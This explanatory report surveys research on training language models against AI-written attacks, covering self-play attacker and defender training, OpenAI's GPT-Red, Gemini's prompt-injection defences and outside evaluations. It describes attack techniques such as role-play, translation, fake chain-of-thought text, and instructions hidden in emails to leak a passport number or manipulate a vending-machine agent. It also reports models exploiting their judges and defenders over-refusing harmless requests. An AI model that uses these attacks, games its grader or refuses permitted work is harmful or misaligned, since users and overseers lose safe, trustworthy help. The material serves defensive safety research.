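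### Which jobs people kept

| Job | Perez and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | No written rules; a classifier learned what counts as offensive from an existing dataset | People wrote 16 principles | People wrote lists of forbidden and permitted content |
| Making attacks | A model | Crowdworkers and a model | A model, using techniques that people had documented |
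| Writing good answers | Not attempted | A model | A model |
| Judging | A classifier | A model for harm, people for helpfulness | The rules supplied the training labels, and a model graded the tests |

In Constitutional Classifiers, people still wrote the rules but gave up most of the routine work in the other three jobs. The rules can be short because the model fills in the detail, but a mistake in them can spread to thousands of examples. Bai and colleagues admitted that they chose their 16 principles in "a fairly ad hoc" way, and thought a wider group of people should develop future versions.

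People also influenced the jobs they had handed over. Researchers and hobbyists had discovered many of the jailbreak styles the model copied, and contractors supplied the pool of harmless text. Most importantly, people attacked the finished system.

### Why people should test machine-made data

A team that writes its own test can include only the kinds of attack it knows about. Holding some techniques out of training helps, but they still come from the team's own collection. If a model wrote the training data, a test written by a similar model may miss the same things. Outside human attackers aren't limited to the team's collection, and they choose their approach after seeing how the defence responds. Their results are therefore the best evidence in these papers on whether a defence resists attacks that the loop behind its training data didn't produce.

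Human testers' successes are also easier to interpret than a percentage. The 4.4% in the automated test could have meant a few scattered failures or one serious weakness, whereas the public challenge showed that at least one universal jailbreak existed. Human testing also exposed problems outside the training data. During the prototype test, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which would have happened even with a perfect classifier.

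The bounty also exposed weaknesses in the judge. The most successful participants often reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or drew out very long replies that scored points through length. Anthropic thinks many of these high-scoring replies were much less useful than an unguarded model's. In the public challenge, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions. People had to inspect the results to find either problem.

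A failed human attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Participants in the prototype bounty could collect their reward with half-detailed answers, so they had little reason to look for better attacks. Some also used language models, so the testing was not entirely human. Government testers have since built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic uses automated tests for quick improvements and human tests as a periodic check, because a team that relies only on synthetic tests can end up with a defence that is good at passing those tests.

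## How do attacking and defending models train against each other?

Most of the defences described so far train on attacks that people or models wrote beforehand. Once a defender resists every attack in this fixed set, it has nothing more to learn from them. An attacker that trains against a fixed defender has a similar problem, because it can keep using one weakness that nobody repairs.

Developers can keep the attacks up to date by updating both models. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta, 2023) updated an attacker and a 65-billion-parameter defender over four rounds, which cut violations by up to 84.7% according to a reward model and 53.7% according to human raters. Self-play updates the models much more often, so each trains against a recent version of the other. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play on an industrial scale, but most published experiments use small open models with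 3 to 14 billion parameters.

### The game and one round of training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write self-play as a game with the objective

$$\min_{A}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right],\qquad x\sim A,\quad y\sim D(x).$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's prompt and $y$ is the defender's reply. The attacker's policy, $A$, gives the probability of each possible prompt, and the defender's policy, $D(x)$, gives the probability of each reply to $x$. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The judge's score, $r$, is higher for safer and better replies, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many prompts and replies. Training pushes the defender to raise this average and the attacker to lower it. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

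In the harmless case of a chatbot that mustn't insult people, one round of training goes like this:

1. The attacker receives a seed request, "Write an insult about my neighbour", and rewrites it as a request for a comedy sketch.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies to it.
3. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
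4. The training program turns these verdicts into rewards for both sides.
5. It then adjusts the attacker so that prompts with above-average rewards become more likely, and does the same for the defender's replies. The next round starts with the changed models.

Some seeds are harmless, such as "Write a compliment for my neighbour". The attacker rewrites these to look suspicious, to try to provoke a refusal. Suppose the verdict on harm is worth 1 point and the verdict on refusal is worth 0.5.

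| Request | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 |

### Why best replies go round in circles

Now suppose a defender can guard against role-play or against requests translated into another language, but not both. An attack never works when the defender guards against it. The table gives the chance that each attack works.

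| | Defender guards against role-play | Defender guards against translation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses role-play | 0% | 60% |
| Attacker uses translation | 30% | 0% |

If the defender guards against role-play, the attacker should switch to translation. The defender should then guard against translation, and the attacker should go back to role-play. The cycle repeats because one side can always do better by changing its strategy.

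The game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, but it requires both sides to mix their moves. If the defender guards against role-play a share $q$ of the time, role-play works with probability $0.6(1-q)$ and translation with probability $0.3q$. The attacker will pick whichever is higher, so the defender does best by making them equal, which happens at $q=2/3$. Each attack then works 20% of the time. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use role-play a third of the time. If the defender always guarded against role-play, the attacker could use translation and succeed 30% of the time.

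Real defenders can learn to resist more than one form of attack, so this game exaggerates the difficulty. But the same cycle can appear if training on the latest attacks weakens a model's resistance to older ones. In this game, the shares settle at the equilibrium if each side always chooses the best reply to the other's whole record, not just its last move. Trainers therefore try to prevent the cycle by making each side respond to a mixture of opponents, either by using many at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, or by keeping past ones.

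In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues tested a version of this at Meta on a model with 7 billion parameters, using moving averages of each model's recent versions to generate the practice prompts and replies. Of the disguised harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak collection, 8.5% worked against the finished defender, compared with 49.5% when they used only the latest versions. They suggest that the models trained without averaging had overfitted to recent changes, which fits the toy game, although averaging may also help by making training steadier.

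Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, keep a pool of past failures. To decide which to replay, their program gives each item $i$ in the pool the priority

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the most recent reward on that item, $n_i$ is how often the program has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items, and $c$ is a constant. The formula favours attacks that the defender still handles badly and attacks it has rarely seen again. Across six published attack methods, success rates against a 7-billion-parameter model fell from between 39% and 95% to between 1% and 3%. The pool has a weakness, though. It drops an attack once the defender resists it, so it can't remind the defender of that attack later. In the toy game, that is exactly the attack that would come back.

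### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues use a single model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role, which avoids holding two models in memory. In each role the model reasons before it answers, but the other role never sees the reasoning, so the attacker can plan how to disguise a request without revealing the plan to the defender. They trained the model on 26,000 seed requests, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half the seeds, and the defender received the rest unchanged. A typical run took two to four hours on four graphics processors.

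The team trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They compared self-play with training only the attacker against a fixed defender, and with training only the defender on fixed attacks. They also tried the two methods that train the defender with and without extra examples of ordinary conversation. The table shows the results with those examples for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. The attack success rates are shares of the prompts in each collection.

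| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Attack success, public "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

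Self-play did better on three of the four attack collections. Its advantage was smaller on the 7-billion-parameter model, where WildJailbreak attacks worked 48.9% of the time after self-play and 56.6% after training on fixed attacks, and HarmBench attacks worked almost equally often after either method. The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, though from a different part of the collection.

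The headline claim that self-play cut attack success by "up to 95%" applies to plain harmful requests, which the models already refused most of the time. On one Llama model, the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation were much harder to stop. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, they worked on 76% of test requests before self-play and 66% after.

Including ordinary conversations in the training data preserved the model's chat quality but weakened its defence against jailbreaks. Without them, self-play cut the WildJailbreak rate to 27.2%, but the model's win rate in a test of chat quality fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the conversations raised the win rate to 38.1% but also raised the WildJailbreak rate to 37.2%.

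### What the equilibrium result guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. In the proof, an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which always scores at least 0. One side could therefore gain by changing its strategy, so the pair can't have been at equilibrium.

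The theorem describes an equilibrium, but the team acknowledges that it does not show training will reach one. It also assumes the attacker can send any prompt, whereas in practice the attacker is a small language model that training penalises for straying far from its original behaviour or from the seed request. The defender gets no practice at resisting kinds of attack that the attacker never writes. The theorem counts a reply as safe if the judge scores it as safe, so a mistaken judge could approve harmful replies even at equilibrium.

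The actual rewards include points for following the required format and staying true to the seed, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat these requirements as limits on what each side may do. The guarantee therefore covers only attackers that stay within those limits, which real attackers don't have to do.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. If a defender gave an unsafe reply to a prompt 10% of the time, scoring −1, and a good reply the other 90%, scoring 0.2, its average would be 0.08, which is above zero even though one reply in ten is harmful. *MAGIC* uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best reply to each prompt separately. Every reply it might give is then safe. But a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words, so it could only come close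 to this standard.

### Separate models for attack and defence

Wen and colleagues also think one model shouldn't play both attacker and defender, because the rewards pull its parameters in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues' results provide some evidence for this. When they trained a Llama model, it refused to write the attack about 25% of the time, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacker's role. Their Qwen models almost never refused, so the problem depends on the starting model.

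MAGIC (February 2026) trains the attacker and defender as separate models. It updates the defender for 15 steps while the attacker is frozen, then freezes the defender and updates the attacker. The model being updated makes several attempts at each task, and MAGIC compares each attempt with the group's average. Before these rounds begin, the attacker learns from thousands of examples in 20 styles of rewriting, because models without this preparation often refused to write attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning behind the harmful examples.

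Wen and colleagues report that attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.5% to 2.3% on WildGuardTest and from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak. For the model that Liu and colleagues had released, they report rates of 25.5% and 44.2%, respectively.

Wen and colleagues then ran five automated attack methods that weren't used in training. The most successful one worked on 75.0% of requests before training and 54.7% afterwards. The success rates of the other four fell from 44–64% to 11–36%. MAGIC beat the released self-play model on all five, by 4 to 12 percentage points. Another test used conversations of up to three turns and tried ten attack strategies on each request. At least one strategy worked on 94.9% of requests before training and 85.4% afterwards, while the success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. MAGIC's gains carry over to unfamiliar attacks, but they are much smaller than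 on WildGuardTest.

Another experiment suggests why. MAGIC's trained attacker succeeded against the original model on 58.0% of requests, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against MAGIC's own defender, the rates were 9.0% and 10.5%. The defender had adapted to the trained attacker so well that the attacker's training no longer helped, but an outside attacker may use other methods.

Independent tests of the self-play model that Liu and colleagues released also found less improvement than the original tests. Liu and colleagues reported that the success rate of public "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 39.0% to 22.2%. Wen and colleagues measured a fall from 32.7% to 32.3%, and Paulus and colleagues found no change from 36.3%. The released model may differ from the version in the 2026 paper, but this part of the improvement doesn't look reliable.

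### Attackers that repeat one trick

An attacker is rewarded for successful prompts, so training does little to push it toward new tactics while an old one still works. Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained against a fixed defender with one trained in self-play, where the defender also trains. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 known tactics. With the fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks used a single tactic, surrounding the harmful request with a detailed story. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%.

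They also calculated an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where $H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$ and $p_k$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $k$. An attacker that used five tactics equally often would score 5. The self-play attacker scored 4.6, and the attacker with a fixed opponent scored 1.9.

Self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied than attacks on a fixed defender, by a measure based on meaning, but in a separate comparison they were only about 4% more varied than attacks from the same model before training. Self-play seems mostly to have stopped the attacker from losing variety, which is useful but less impressive than discovering many new kinds of attack.

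Training the defender alongside the attacker was the main remedy for repetitive attacks, because a repeated trick stopped working. Hidden reasoning also mattered, since self-play without it produced the least varied attacks of all. Liu and colleagues also rewarded the attacker for keeping harmful seed requests harmful and harmless ones harmless when it rewrote them. Wen and colleagues relied on their 20 starting styles and report that the attacker began to combine them during training, for example by adding translation to role-play.

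None of these measures makes the attacker write prompts that look nothing like ordinary language. Paulus and colleagues deliberately kept their attacker's prompts close to readable text. Two methods that write readable attacks succeeded against their defender on 7.2% and 10.0% of requests, down from 45.0% and 48.8%. A method that searches for unreadable strings still succeeded on 25.3%, down from 61.6%. Paulus and colleagues suggest using a separate filter to catch such strings.

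### Defenders that refuse everything

Self-play systems discourage the defender from refusing everything by mixing in harmless seed prompts and rewarding it for answering them. Under the reward table, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refused everything would average 1 point, compared with 1.5 for a perfect defender and 0 for one that answered everything.

The defender also has to act when it isn't sure whether a request is harmful. Suppose a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, and any answer to a harmful request would be harmful. With the weights used in MAGIC, refusing earns $1.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5+p$ on average, while answering earns $1.5(1-p)-1.5p=1.5-3p$. Refusing is better whenever $p$ is above 0.25, so the defender should refuse many requests that are more likely to be harmless than harmful. Some over-refusal therefore follows from the rewards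 themselves. A developer could reduce it by raising the weight on refusal, but this would probably let more attacks through.

Wen and colleagues compared several versions of their training on Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns cover harmless requests written in a suspicious style and plain requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that work | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered |
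|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Harmful requests without an attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full version let more attacks through than the two simpler ones. Its advantage was that it blocked most attacks while answering nearly as many harmless requests as the original model. In Paulus and colleagues' experiments, however, training against an attacker that kept changing made the defender more robust. 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 16.6% when the defender trained against a fixed attacker. The benefit of training both sides is therefore clearer for the balance between safety and usefulness than for robustness alone.

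The remedies also work less well on some models. Liu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained without hidden reasoning answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests. Hidden reasoning raised this to 85.2%, and adding ordinary conversations raised it to 93.6%. But the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded also rose, from 2.4% to 14.0% and then to 21.4%. Paulus and colleagues' Llama defender answered 69.9% of disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training, even though their method rewarded it for answering them.

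### Models that exploit the judge

Both sides learn from the judge's verdicts, so either can benefit from its mistakes. Paulus and colleagues note that a strictly zero-sum reward can let the attacker win by making the defender write gibberish. The defender scores badly because gibberish is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer, but training against such attacks teaches it little about jailbreaks. They therefore reward the attacker only when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. An attack that changes the seed's meaning can't win.

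Paulus and colleagues also changed how the judge works. Language models are unreliable at scoring single replies, so the judge compares two replies and picks the better one. When they went back to separate scores, the share of WildJailbreak attacks that worked rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. Rewards during training had looked better with separate scores, which suggests the models were learning to exploit the judge. They caution that a better scoring model might close some of the gap.

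Liu and colleagues looked for the same problem by training a model with one judge, Qwen3Guard, and testing it with another, WildGuard. The model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than one trained with WildGuard itself. Attack success also fell when other judges scored new attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from overfitting to the training judge.

MAGIC's results are less reassuring. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard for both training and most of their testing. On plain harmful requests from HarmBench, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's replies that Qwen3Guard classed as harmful fell from 25.0% to 1.9% after training. With GPT-4o as judge, the share fell from 25.6% to 13.4%, about half the improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute such differences to GPT-4o's finer and stricter scoring. But the two judges had classed almost the same share of the original model's replies as harmful, so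 the defender may also have learned to write replies that Qwen3Guard passes without becoming as safe as those results suggest.

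## Does training against an AI attacker make a released model harder to break?

The self-play experiments above used small research models, but OpenAI has applied the method to a product. In July 2026 it released GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol (the flagship), Terra and Luna (the cheapest), after training them partly on attacks that GPT-Red had written. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injections far better than earlier models did. However, most of the attacks in those tests also came from GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 showed no clear improvement in OpenAI's jailbreak tests.

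### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI trained it by self-play against a varied set of defenders, including the company's most robust earlier models. In each round, the training program picked a defender partway through a task, such as answering a question from a set of emails. It then gave GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outsider.

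OpenAI tried to limit GPT-Red to what a real attacker could do. According to Wallace and colleagues, it could change either one tool response, which is the text returned by a search, an inbox or another tool, or a few unprivileged files, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions. It usually saw the user's latest message and the text it was going to replace. It could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and it received no reward if that version broke the rules. Unlike most outsiders, it sometimes saw a full record of how the defender had responded, often with the probability of each token.

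The scenarios covered web browsing, email and calendars, calls to software functions, and coding. In some, GPT-Red had to put its attack in an image, such as an advert on a web page.

OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on what it calls direct prompt injection, where the attack is a chat message, rather than text hidden in a document, meant to override higher-priority instructions, usually the developer's. In one harmless scenario, the developer tells the model never to reveal a PIN and the attacker tries to get it. The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but is trying to break the developer's rule rather than get dangerous help. A smaller part of the training covered jailbreaks and used a rubric to score how close each reply came to the most harmful possible answer.

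Wallace and colleagues call the result the largest safety training run ever documented. They also ran a smaller controlled experiment on direct injections to test whether training the attacker was worthwhile. They trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defenders that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

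### How strong the attacker became

OpenAI's best-known result measures how well GPT-Red attacks other models, not how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks. OpenAI replicated a 2025 competition, run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which people attacked AI agents with indirect prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios.

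Being able to test attacks on the defender probably explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5, which didn't have GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts first. GPT-Red did even better.

OpenAI also had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to steal data from its coding agent, Codex, which was running on GPT-5.4 mini. The test used ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Both attackers could carry lessons from one task to the next, and each made three separate runs. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones.

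The other trial targeted Vendy, an agent built by the company Andon Labs that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system. The result doesn't measure GPT-5.6's defences, but it suggests that GPT-Red was a serious opponent to train against.

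### GPT-5.6 under attack

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task and coding agents altogether.

OpenAI has reported the results in several places and in several different units.

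| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, attacking each model afresh | 0.05% of attempts worked on Sol |
| Indirect injections, competition replica | GPT-Red, attacking each model afresh | 3.77% of attempts worked on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna |
| "Fake chain of thought", a class of direct injection | An attacker trained by OpenAI | Success fell from above 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on Sol |
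| OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark | OpenAI's collection | Sol failed six times less often than the best production model of four months before |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People | None worked |

The figures for indirect injections come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which notes independent testing is still needed.

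GPT-Red's 84% success rate against GPT-5.1 on the competition replica can't be compared directly with its rate of under 4% against GPT-5.6, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) divides successful attacks by the attacker's queries to the defender, so an attacker that broke every scenario on its 25th query would score only 4%. GPT-5.6 is clearly harder for GPT-Red to break, but these figures don't show by how much. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* also points out that a failure rate of about 3.8% adds up over hundreds of attempts.

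On some of the held-out tests, nearly half of the attacks may still have worked, far more than the 0.05%. MIT Technology Review reports that more than 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. That is a big improvement, but many attacks still succeed. Some of the model's remaining failures may be grading errors, and these tests leave out the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products.

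The fall in "fake chain of thought" attacks is good evidence that GPT-Red can find weaknesses that matter. In these attacks, planted text imitates the defender's own reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. Independent researchers also devised this attack, though OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red found its version before they first described theirs. Either way, training on GPT-Red's version protects GPT-5.6 against an attack that people outside the company were already trying.

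GPT-Red covers other kinds of attack less well. It has trouble with long conversations and isn't yet very good at using images. OpenAI partly makes up for these gaps by giving GPT-Red an attack that people have found and asking it for all the variations.

### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red?

Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with earlier releases, not with a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Much else changed between releases, so the comparison can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution. The company had also been using weaker versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement by Wallace and colleagues.

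The difference matters for one test in the system card, which scores each model's resistance to known injections through connectors (links to services such as email) and to stronger attacks through search and function calls. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search and function calls | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | Not given | 0.910 |

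Nearly all the improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2. If the announcement is right, this was before any of GPT-Red's predecessors had contributed to training. The rise from 0.697 to 0.910 on the harder attacks came later, when OpenAI was certainly using those predecessors. That fits the claim that AI-written attacks helped, as does the result of the small controlled experiment. Together they make it likely that GPT-Red deserves a good part of the credit, though its exact share is unknown.

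### Refusals and jailbreaks

A model could also resist injections by ignoring too much of what it reads. But an agent asked to follow a setup guide has to act on the instructions in it. Self-play discourages the defender from distrusting everything it reads, because its reward also depends on finishing its original task. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's general abilities, wrote special tasks to look for over-refusal, and found that normal capabilities were unaffected. The announcement gives no figures for these checks, so outsiders largely have to trust the result.

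OpenAI's filters for cybersecurity requests, which run around the model and are separate from its training against GPT-Red, do inconvenience some users. They block about ten times more potentially harmful activity with Sol than with earlier models, and the company admits that they can interfere with harmless work.

OpenAI found that Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors, including GPT-5.5. The test used multi-turn jailbreaks from internal red teaming, without the classifiers that protect the finished product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in August, reports similar results. OpenAI is still changing the test and describes the results as directional, but a model that had become much harder to jailbreak would probably have shown some improvement. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since GPT-Red had less practice at jailbreaks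 and long conversations.

In a separate automated effort, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, so these may no longer work.

OpenAI says its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, responds more safely than Sol to difficult requests, including some from human red teaming, and refuses fewer requests unnecessarily. This would be the right kind of improvement, but OpenAI doesn't credit it to training against an AI attacker, and the comparison is again the company's own.

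### What happened when attackers adapted to Gemini

A year before GPT-Red, Google DeepMind used machine-written attacks to train Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and a test that would have misled the researchers if they had done no further testing.

In the main scenarios, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a calendar invitation. The instructions are meant to make Gemini pass on the user's passport number when the user asks for a summary. Three automated methods searched for instructions that would work on many different users. TAP and Actor-Critic wrote ordinary language, while Beam Search assembled random-looking strings.

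To build the training data, the team generated varied conversations and used the three methods to write thousands of successful injections. It then paired each injection with a safe reply that ignored it and did what the user had asked. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show whether the training also helped the model resist injections in a tool it had not been trained on.

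The team first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks it had developed against Gemini 2.0. These had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then ran the attack searches again, this time against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best attack from each search worked.

| Scenario and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
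| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models in a public ranking of chat quality, so the training doesn't seem to have made it less useful. But a real attacker would choose the best method, and in the calendar scenario the best method worked almost as well after the training as before.

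Even this test partly favoured the defence, because the team had used the same three methods to write the training attacks. Shi and colleagues say that any protection against other methods is "unquantifiable". But they also suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language, which would hide some of the training's benefit.

In the calendar scenario, a much simpler defence did more than the training. The team placed a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With the warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5, so the training added a little protection. The warning is a problem when users want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also think it may be too closely fitted to their simple tests, in which the attacker needed only one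 extra action from the model.

The Gemini results make OpenAI's perfect score against the 2025 human attacks less impressive. The attackers were targeting older models and couldn't adjust their attacks for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also has evidence that attacks can be specific to a model. In an early training run with nine defenders, attacks that GPT-Red had developed against one defender didn't always work on the others.

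GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 are a better test, because GPT-Red could query the model and revise its drafts. But GPT-5.6 had trained on earlier attacks from GPT-Red, so, like MAGIC's defender in the previous section, it may have learned patterns specific to that attacker as well as more general caution.

### Tests by outsiders

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) is an independent check on Sol. It compares ordinary injections, which have a preset goal, with "near-target" injections, which push the agent towards a wrong result close to the user's task. For example, if a user asked an agent to book a table for seven o'clock, a near-target attack might get it to book for eight. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks.

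| Model | Preset goal, one try | Near-target error, one try | Near-target error, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

Sol's low rate for preset goals supports OpenAI's claim that it resists ordinary injections, though every other model in the table did about as well. Its results on near-target errors were among the worst. One possible reason is that GPT-Red practised goals such as stealing data and running untrusted code, and OpenAI's indirect tests count an attack as successful when it makes the model do something outside the user's request. A defender that learns to spot such intrusions may still miss a small change to the task it was already doing. Most of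 these errors were mild. When the near-target outcome was harmful, the attacks worked on Sol only 2.1% of the time with one try and 5.7% with three.

Outside tests can also go wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-scored a set of recorded attacks and found a success rate of 21.7% when it counted every case in which the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, but only 1.2% when it checked what the agent had done with the tool. A separate fault removed 91% of the attacks before the agent could read them but still counted them as trials, which would make almost any agent look safe. *On Task, Off Track* avoids both mistakes by checking the key details of each action and counting only the injections that the agent reached, so its near-target results deserve to be taken seriously.

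None of the models in that comparison faced an attacker trained specifically to beat it. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that training an outside attacker model against GPT-5.6 Terra raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%. The same attacker reached only 7.3% on Sol, which it hadn't trained against. GPT-Red had finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6, so OpenAI's figures don't cover an attacker that keeps learning from the released model.

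For the same reason, an outside attacker's low success rate may reflect a lack of training against that model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Shade, an attacker model from the security company Gray Swan, to test injections in 85 realistic agent tasks. Shade had trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing Shade's results across models.

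## Do AI attackers find more jailbreaks than human testers?

In Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards, its AI attacker Anvil, announced in November 2026, found more serious jailbreaks than human testers did, and found them much sooner. But the human testers came up with more kinds of attack. Few other experiments have given an AI and skilled people the same task against the same defences.

### How Anvil works

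Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions at once. Each session sends a request to the guarded model and uses the reply to adjust its next request, so an attack can develop over a long conversation. Researchers can give the sessions a few starting ideas.

Anthropic had relied on contractors and bug bounties to test its safeguards. 智东西 reports that as the safeguards improved, these testers found it harder to find serious flaws in the time they had. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) states that in February 2026 the company set out to build a method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, and hoped that such a method would eventually keep it ahead of state-backed teams.

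The attacking Claude has to run without its usual safeguards. When Anthropic switched them on in one test, they blocked up to 97% of attack sessions, usually at the first request. Outsiders therefore can't copy Anvil just by setting the public version of Claude to attack itself. They could try an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, but Anvil does better on stronger models, so a weaker one would probably find less.

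### Questions about biological weapons

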